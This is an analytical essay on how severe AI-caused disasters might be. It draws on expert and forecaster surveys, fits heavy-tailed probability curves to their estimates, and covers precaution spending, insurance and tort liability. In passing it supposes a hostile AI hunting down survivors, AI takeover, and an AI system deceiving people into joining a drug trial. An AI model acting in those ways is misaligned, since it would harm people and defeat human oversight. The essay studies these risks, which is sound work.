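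If these three probabilities are 20%, 10% and 1%, their product is 0.02%. Halving any one of them halves the product, so it can be a mistake to put nearly all effort into prevention. Food stores and isolated shelters may be worth having even if they don't make a catastrophe less likely.

The formula is correct even when the layers are related, as long as each chance takes account of the earlier failures. The danger, as with backup AI providers, is treating the failures as independent. Suppose each of three layers independently fails against 10% of ordinary threats, so that 0.1% get through all three. If 2% of all threats could defeat every layer at once, about 2.1% would get through, 21 times as many. Cappelen and colleagues give the same warning about their four layers. These are scientific barriers to powerful AI, a ban on it, AI goals compatible with human survival, and reliable oversight.

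A hostile AI is the clearest example of a threat that could defeat several layers at once. An AI that wanted no rivals could look for survivors and destroy what they rebuilt, whereas a virus doesn't search for people in shelters and the effects of a nuclear war fade. Evidence that people would recover from plagues and wars is therefore most useful for AI disasters that end by themselves, such as a single attack with a pathogen or the failure of a power grid. It is of little use for disasters in which the AI is still operating and has a reason to keep attacking survivors.

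## What forecasts and surveys imply about the spread of harm

Theory doesn't settle how AI harm would be distributed between small losses and extinction, so some researchers have asked people for probability estimates. Most surveys cover only one threshold, usually extinction, so they give no information about smaller harms. A few surveys have the same respondents estimate the chance of harm at two or more levels of severity. The gap between these estimates shows how quickly respondents expect the chance of harm to fall as severity increases.

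### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

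The panel also considered a far larger AI-related catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
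| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts evidently don't think a longer dangerous period makes slow progress the riskier path. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the scenarios differ in both how fast AI improves and how capable it is by 2030, so part of the gap may exist because weaker AI is less dangerous.

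With rapid progress, the risk grows by about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by half that afterwards. One would expect this slowdown if, in many futures, the dangerous period ends around the middle of the century.

### A curve through two points

To compare these answers with the record of wars or terrorism, one can turn each probability into an expected number of events. If events happen at random at a constant rate, a chance p of at least one corresponds to an average of −ln(1 − p) events. The 62% then becomes 0.97 events by 2050, the 5% becomes 0.051 and the 1% becomes 0.010. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the lower threshold of 50. For rapid progress, the tail index of a power law through the two points is

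a = ln(0.97 / 0.051) / ln(16,000,000) ≈ 0.18

For slow progress it is 0.28. An event ten times larger would be only 1.5 to 1.9 times rarer, whereas a terrorist attack ten times larger is about 25 times rarer.

The calculation uses two thresholds that don't quite match. An event could meet the lower one by costing $100 billion without killing anyone, while the upper one counts only deaths, over five years instead of in a single event. If experts had given only a 40% chance of an event with 50 deaths, the index would be 0.14 to 0.24. The lower question also didn't specify a speed of progress. If the 62% would have been 80% under rapid progress and 50% under slow progress, the range would narrow to 0.21 to 0.26. Neither change would bring the index close to that of terrorism.

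The comparison with terrorism is slightly unfair because the terrorism index describes thousands of attacks that happened, whereas the LEAP figure also reflects uncertainty about what kind of world AI will produce. Someone who thought AI would be either fairly safe or extremely dangerous would draw a flat curve even if the true curve were steep in both cases.

More basically, two points don't determine the shape of the curve between them. The last column of the table assumes that ordinary AI disasters follow a curve as steep as terrorism's, plus a separate 5% chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people. These assumptions fit the rapid-progress answers exactly as well as the single power law does.

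| Chance by 2050 of at least this many deaths | One power law, slow progress | One power law, rapid progress | Steep curve plus separate catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 43% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 11% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 million | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| 10 million | 3% | 11% | 5% |
| 800 million | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Asking forecasters one more question, about the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people, would easily distinguish the two shapes, which imply answers of 43% and 6%. The forecasters' comments suggest that they disagree about this middle range. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. In their view, most of the harm would fall well below the upper threshold.

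### Cybercrime and democratic backsliding

LEAP also asked about two harms that build up over time. One is losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts imply growth of 14% and 22% a year, both slower than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025.

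In the rapid scenario, experts gave a one in four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion, a third above the median. If the forecast follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the chance of losses passing about $190 billion is 1%. The experts therefore expect a fairly narrow range for yearly cybercrime losses, even though they expect a nearly flat curve for deadly events. This may be partly because the yearly total combines many separate frauds, which makes it more predictable than the size of the worst attack.

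The other question was how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia already are, and the median expert expected little change when no scenario was specified. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least four would be authoritarian and a 5% chance that at least five would be.

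These answers are close to what independent risks would produce. If each of the eight democracies had a 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of losing at least two would be 25%, and of losing at least three, 6%. If AI were likely to topple many democracies together, the 6% figure would be much closer to the 25%. The answers are too rounded to prove much, but they suggest that the experts expect political control to be lost in some countries and kept in others. The answers don't show whether a country could later recover.

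### More thresholds on forecasting sites

*Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an undated post apparently from early 2025, collects forecasts for disasters of different severity from the forecasting site Metaculus and from Manifold, a betting market that mostly uses play money. Metaculus users gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction before 2032 would kill at least 100 people or cost $1 billion, and a 25% chance that one would kill at least 1,000 people or cost $200 billion.

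The second threshold is 10 times higher in deaths but 200 times higher in dollars. The same two answers therefore give a tail index of 0.75 for deaths, about the same as for cyber events, and 0.32 for dollars.

A third point comes from the site's questions about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Users gave a 33% chance of one this century and a 40% chance that, if one happened, AI would cause it. Together these imply about a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Users' median date for a catastrophe was around 2036, so roughly half of that chance, or 6.6%, falls before then.

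Extrapolating from the first two points gives much lower chances. Extending the curve with an index of 0.75 gives about 0.001%, and extending the dollar version, with each death counted as $10 million, gives 0.9%. In both cases the curve flattens towards the top, as it would if there were a second peak. This is more direct evidence of a second peak than LEAP provides, but still weak, because different people answered each question and the first two questions covered only malfunctions.

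Thinly traded markets are even less reliable. On Manifold, the chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 1,000 people before 2029 stood at 55%, and the chance that one would kill at least 10,000 stood at 56%. The second can't be higher than the first, but each market had fewer than 15 traders, and none had corrected the mistake.

### Five levels of severity

The most detailed survey of this kind is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause by 2030.

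| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

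On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The next table also gives their estimates for a scenario in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, no new measures | With practical measures |
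|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 16.6% | 7% |

The measures cut these chances by 40% to 60%, but they lowered the average severity of each risk by only about half a level or less. The experts seem to expect safeguards to reduce harm more often than they prevent it. But the survey didn't define the measures, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

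The top level is the main weakness for studying graded harm. It covers everything from a million deaths to extinction, a factor of about 8,000, which is the range where people disagree about whether there is a gap. The 21.5% at this level could consist entirely of recoverable disasters or entirely of extinction.

A risk can also reach the top level without killing anyone. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including a total surveillance state and authoritarian lock-in, and MIT FutureTech says experts had to rate each risk by the highest level it reached on any of them. It is also unclear whether the financial thresholds apply to one event or to a five-year total. Under LEAP's slow forecast, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would pass $100 billion within five years without any unusual event, although AI would cause only part of them.

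Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of 800 million deaths from AI by 2030. Combining those figures with the 21.5% would give a tail index between 0.6 and 1.2, several times higher than LEAP's. Much of the difference probably comes from the easier ways to reach the top level and from the choice of experts. Most of the experts were specialists in AI risk who rated only the risks they knew best, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than others.

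### What averages hide

The mean severity in a forecast can fall at a level that nobody expects. If half of a panel were certain of level 1 and half of level 5, the mean would be 3. Averaging the points for each level separately avoids this mistake, because level 3 would receive no points.

In the Delphi result for dangerous capabilities, the mean severity was 3.49 and 21.5% of the points were at level 5, so the remaining 78.5% must average about 3.1. Even if as many of those points as possible were at level 1, at least 54% of the total would have to be at levels 2 to 4. The experts as a group therefore expect a good deal of intermediate harm, at least up to a million deaths.

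Individual experts may still have much narrower expectations than the group. If five experts each put 80 points on a different level and 5 points on each of the others, the average would be 20 points at every level. Someone who trusted all five equally would be right to expect graded harm, even though none of the five expects it.

Averages can also depend on a few people. The mean would be 21.5% if everyone gave about that figure, or if four fifths of the panel gave 5% and the rest gave 87.5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. The data are public, so other researchers can check whether the panel's estimates fall into two distinct groups.

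The method of averaging also affects the group estimate. In October 2024, six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of an AI disaster on the scale of a million deaths within ten years. Their answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published a geometric average of 9.7%, which gives more weight to low answers, while the ordinary average is 17%. One member said, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%".

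Metaculus provides an even clearer example of a middling figure that few people believe. Its forecasters estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will reduce the population by 95% or more. In early 2025 the overall estimate was 50%, but a quarter of forecasters gave 15% or less and another quarter gave 87.5% or more.

### From catastrophe to extinction

That question is central to the dispute about two peaks because it concerns how often a very large disaster would stop short of killing nearly everyone. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe in older forecasts gives the same information indirectly.

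According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It defined catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The Metaculus figures in the table are from September 2023 and define near-extinction as a 95% fall in population. All the forecasts run to 2100.

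| Forecasters | Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction or near-extinction | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Metaculus | AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Metaculus | Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
| Metaculus | Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |

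The experts thought an AI catastrophe was about six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups roughly agreed on the chance that such a catastrophe would cause extinction. Metaculus users put that chance much higher. In every row, an AI catastrophe is far more likely to cause extinction than a nuclear war or an engineered plague is. This fits the argument that a hostile AI could hunt down survivors, while most other disasters end by themselves.

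An older survey found the same contrast. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked people at a conference in Oxford how likely various risks were to kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. The median answers were 10%, 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI, and 60%, 5% and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic.

The AI curve in that survey is flat between a billion deaths and extinction, which is the clearest form of a second peak. But the survey was small and informal, and its question covered only superintelligent AI, which excludes accidents and misuse of weaker systems, the most likely sources of intermediate harm.

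The Metaculus share has since fallen, from 50% in early 2025 to 30% that November, on a question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) that asks directly about a 95% fall in population. By October 2025, Metaculus' estimate of the chance of a malfunction before 2032 that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion had risen from 25% to 40%. The site's users had come to expect more disasters of moderate size and fewer that kill almost everyone. They also became less likely to blame AI for a catastrophe of any kind, with that probability falling from 40% to 25% by June 2026 (468 forecasters).

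Some of the change may be due to differences in who answered. The 2023 figures also gave extra weight to people with good track records, so they aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Even so, the estimate fell from 50% to 30% within a year, with no catastrophe to learn from, so it is a poor basis for precise conclusions about the top of the curve.

### How a cap creates a peak

A high share of extinctions doesn't have to mean that extinction has a separate cause. Deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so a heavy-tailed curve runs into a limit. Suppose that disasters follow a power law and that any disaster big enough to kill more people than exist simply kills everyone. Among disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, the share that kill everyone is then

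P(everyone dies | at least a tenth die) = 10^(−a)

The table shows how such disasters would divide.

| Tail index (a) | A tenth to half of humanity dies | Half or more, but not everyone | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
| 1.4 | 89% | 7% | 4% |

With an index of 0.2, close to the LEAP estimate, nearly two thirds of these catastrophes end in extinction and few stop just short of it. A graph of the outcomes would have a tall peak at extinction, even though a single smooth process produced all of them.

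Each share in the forecasts corresponds to an index. The index is 0.60 for the tournament experts' 25% and 0.75 for the superforecasters' 18%. It is about 0.27 for the 55% from Metaculus in 2023, which is within the range from LEAP, and about 0.53 for the later 30%. The shares for engineered pathogens and nuclear war give steeper curves, with indices of about 1.4 and 1.7. The AI forecasts are therefore compatible with either one very flat curve or two separate peaks.

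The weak point is the assumption that a disaster whose modelled death toll exceeds the world's population would leave no survivors. The last isolated groups may be much harder to kill than the first billion people. Cirillo and Taleb's method for epidemics takes this possibility to an extreme by mapping the world's population to infinity, so that no disaster kills everyone. But even with this method, an index of 0.2 implies that about half of the catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity would kill at least 95%. The peak would move slightly below extinction, and the loss would be permanent only if the survivors could not rebuild.

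### Why the numbers differ so much

The format in which people answer a question can change their estimates enormously. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. People who rarely think about tiny probabilities may treat 1% as the lowest possible answer. In a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested this. If the effect is strongest for the rarest events, it could flatten a curve like LEAP's by inflating its upper end.

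Participants also selected themselves. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. More than half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Betting markets have a different problem, because nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this on Manifold with a question about extinction before 2030 that closes early and returns the stakes, so traders can profit only from price changes. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found his version at 13% and an ordinary version at 5%.

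Discussion doesn't seem to remove these differences. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the record of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction.

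The two groups came much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at some point in the next thousand years. The worried group gave this a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Because the question had both a longer horizon and a wider set of outcomes, the answers don't show how much of the sceptics' 30% was for harm short of extinction. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the worried group expected this in 2045. Their disagreement was therefore more about when people would lose control than whether they would.

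## What the spread of harm means for precaution

Forecasts don't settle whether AI disasters would come in every size or be mostly very small or very large. Some precautions make sense either way. Better security against the theft of AI models, for example, could prevent disasters large and small. But a government that can afford either food reserves and backup power or research on controlling superintelligence, not both, has to guess how much of the harm would come from mid-sized disasters.

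### Where the expected deaths fall

The table breaks down the expected deaths from this century's worst AI disaster by the size of the disaster. Both cases have a 1% chance of extinction, and all the numbers are invented.

| Deaths in the worst disaster | Chance (graded) | Chance (two-peaked) | Expected deaths (graded) | Expected deaths (two-peaked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 99% | 6,000 | 9,900 |
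| 1 million | 25% | 0% | 250,000 | 0 |
| 100 million | 10% | 0% | 10 million | 0 |
| 2 billion | 4% | 0% | 80 million | 0 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1% | 1% | 80 million | 80 million |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 170 million | 80 million |

In the graded case, the three middle rows account for 53% of expected deaths, nearly all of them from disasters that kill 2 billion people. Halving the chance of each middle row would save 45 million expected lives in the graded case and none in the two-peaked case. Halving the chance of extinction would save 40 million in both. If both measures cost the same, someone who counted only people alive today would slightly prefer to halve the middle rows in the graded case.

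Counting future generations changes this. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) contrasts two views. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction harms only people who already exist. On the total view, it also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

If humanity's survival would allow 8 trillion more people to live, counting them equally with people alive today raises the expected loss from extinction to about 80 billion lives, nearly 900 times the loss from the middle rows. Halving the chance of extinction becomes the better precaution even if each future life counts only one seven-thousandth as much as a present one.

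The disasters in the middle rows can still matter to future generations if they make a permanent loss more likely. If one in ten disasters that killed 2 billion people led to a collapse without recovery, those collapses would add 0.4 percentage points to the 1% chance of extinction. Preventing recoverable disasters would then be a substantial part of protecting the long-term future.

### How much to spend

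*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a case for large spending without counting the benefit to future generations. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones allows for the limited effect of spending, and his baseline estimate of the right amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, and the exceptions mainly combine a low risk with ineffective spending.

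The weakest input is the effect of spending, which nobody has measured. Jones assumes that half the risk can be removed and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. He also models only survival and extinction. In the invented example with graded harm, the average person's risk of dying in the worst disaster is 2.1% instead of 1%, so removing that risk would be worth about $210,000 per American.

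### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails could overwhelm this kind of calculation. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more when people are already poor. A standard formula for the value of consuming an amount c is

U(c) = c^(1−α) / (1 − α)

where a higher α means a stronger aversion to risk. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely. If α is 3, each fall is also a hundred times worse, so it adds ten times as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is infinite. If α is 1.5, each fall is only about three times worse and the total is finite.

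Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, explains that such tails may be hard to rule out because past data contain few extreme events. People therefore remain unsure how widely outcomes can vary, and that uncertainty makes the tail heavier. Under his "dismal theorem", the expected loss can then be infinite unless the modeler limits how bad an outcome can be.

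He sets the limit by giving civilization's survival a value, much as agencies value a life. If λ is that value as a multiple of consumption, p is the chance of a life-ending catastrophe and α is 2, people should be willing to give up this share of consumption to remove the risk:

λp / (1 + λp)

In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and p is 0.5%, which gives a share of 83%. If λ were 100, the share would be 33%, and if it were 10,000, it would be 98%. A cap therefore makes the answer finite but heavily dependent on the cap chosen.

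Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. For example, if zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. He distinguishes weak tail dominance, in which rare events matter a great deal but the answer converges as the analysis includes rarer ones, from strong tail dominance, in which it never converges. An upper limit on global warming would rule out the strong form for climate change.

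Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not account for what policies can do. A government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the loss, and the risk of a huge asteroid that nobody could deflect gives no reason to prefer one policy over another. His historical evidence is less relevant to AI because it comes from a period without a global catastrophe. He found that the distribution of falls in national output since 1950 had too thin a tail for the theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion.

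AI can't kill more people than exist, so Nordhaus's objection to infinite losses also applies to deaths from AI. Weak tail dominance is still possible, because the largest disasters account for much of the expected harm when the tail index is below 1. Counting future generations strengthens this dominance by raising the cap on losses. None of this requires harm to be graded, since Weitzman's 83% comes from a single chance of a life-ending event.

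Few people have applied the theorem to AI. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, though he thought climate change more worrying. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) applies the theorem to catastrophic risks in general, including AI. He recommends that agencies still compare costs and benefits, but also give a plausible argument in words whenever the result depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, Jones's estimate points in the same direction as the theorem without relying on it. None of these three sources estimates how heavy the tail of AI harm is.

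### Waiting for disasters or acting first

Societies can wait for moderate disasters and learn from them, or restrict AI before any occur. Waiting avoids unnecessary rules. Phillips-Robins warns that a simple rule against catastrophic risk isn't enough to decide what to do about AI, because AI might either cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. But societies can learn from moderate disasters only if these happen often enough to come before an irreversible one, are visible enough for people to identify the cause, and are small enough for society to recover.

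If recoverable disasters happen at a rate of m a year and irreversible ones at a rate of x, the chance that a recoverable one comes first is

m / (m + x)

Suppose the chance of an unrecoverable disaster, x, is 0.5% a year. In a graded world where the chance of a recoverable disaster, m, is 20% a year, a recoverable disaster comes first 98% of the time. If people recognise AI's role in only one in ten of these disasters, the chance of a useful warning falls to 80%. In a two-peaked world where m is 0.1%, the chance of a useful warning is 17% even if people always recognise AI's role. If people always recognise AI's role but need three warnings before they act, the chance that all three come in time is 93% in the graded world and 0.5% in the two-peaked one.

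A warning is also useless if people ignore it or respond too late. South Korea learned from MERS, but according to the Australian Treasury lecture, many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and tests in early 2020, despite SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks. Weitzman makes a similar point about greenhouse gases, which keep warming the planet long after people decide to cut emissions.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher who replied to Cappelen and colleagues, doubts that either approach is reliable. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, nobody should choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm. But the principle leaves open whether to judge choices separately or together. Suppose officials forbid anything with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 200 new AI systems each add 0.01%. Each system is well under the limit, but together they add a risk of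 about 2%. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge each choice separately, as they often have with climate change.

This problem affects both the decisive and the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh distinguishes. Many small steps can add up to a catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, or gradually weaken society. But Vredenburgh thinks an accident is less likely to prompt a ban in time when the risk is accumulative, because a weakening system may absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and as long as they could borrow from each other, no failure led to stricter rules. Central banks now use stress tests to look for such weaknesses before a crisis, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for AI's effects on society.

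Waiting also faces a moral objection. A regulator who deliberately allowed accidents in order to win support for a ban would be using the victims as a means to an end. A regulator who just had loose rules would avoid that objection, but would have to hope for an accident severe enough to cause a ban and mild enough to survive, which is reasonable only if harm is graded.

### What insurance can cover

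Insurance could make companies pay for risk before a disaster, since riskier customers pay higher premiums. But *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss as a criterion for insurability. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to manage losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly uses about $20 billion as an amount insurers could mostly or fully cover.

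| Size of loss | Who could pay |
|---|---|
| Below hundreds of millions of dollars | Ordinary insurers |
| Up to the low tens of billions | Insurers, perhaps with help from a fund shared by AI companies |
| Larger losses that leave a working government | Mostly governments |
| Extinction | Nobody |

Disasters in the third row could do much of their damage indirectly. Trout and colleagues report that the 9/11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, only $56 billion of it from deaths and property damage. Insurers then stopped covering terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues worry that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could similarly cost the economy trillions. Insurers are already retreating from AI risk, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation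 and Adoption* (Allen, 2026).

The American nuclear industry shares its losses in layers. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues favour a similar arrangement for AI. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the leading AI companies, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Dattani works for the company behind the insurance report, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Such an insurer would work best if its members suffered losses at different times, but a weakness shared by all their models could bankrupt it.

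### Charging for risks that nobody can insure

Liability law has a similar limit. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance allow, so a trillion-dollar judgment deters it little more than any other judgment that would bankrupt it. Liability has nevertheless gained political support in the United States. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators for civil and criminal liability.

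*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for uninsurable risk when they cause a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each victim an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

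Such awards would face legal obstacles because courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award 200 times the actual harm. Weil replies that legislatures could change the rules. He accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but notes that regulators face the same problem before anything has gone wrong. He rejects the nuclear model because it limits companies' liability. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

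The proposal depends on smaller harms being common. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that it would fail for risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. In his example, the company pays the $2 billion only if the smaller harm occurs. If one in ten such deployments caused a smaller harm, the expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the expected loss. Courts could correct this by awarding $20 billion, about as much as insurers could cover. If only one in a hundred deployments caused a smaller harm, the award would have to be $200 billion.

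With awards limited to $20 billion, smaller harms therefore have to be at least 50 times as common as a $1 trillion catastrophe. Phillips-Robins cites a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of extinction, which raises the required ratio to 30,000. On a power law with tail index a, losses of at least $10 million, the total in Weil's example, are 100,000^a times as common as losses of at least $1 trillion. That ratio is about 5,000 for the cyber tail index of 0.74, but only 8 to 25 if dollar losses follow the flatter curves implied by the LEAP forecasts. Many of the smaller harms would also give no sign of a catastrophic risk.

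Weil would also require companies to buy more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that they start paying before any harm occurs. But insurers base premiums on the awards they expect to pay, so premiums would be too low for the same reason.

Liability could even make warnings rarer. In a reply under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that companies might eliminate the smaller harms without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages largely on how closely the smaller harms are connected to that risk. Without that adjustment, a company that halved its smaller accidents would pay half as much, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same.
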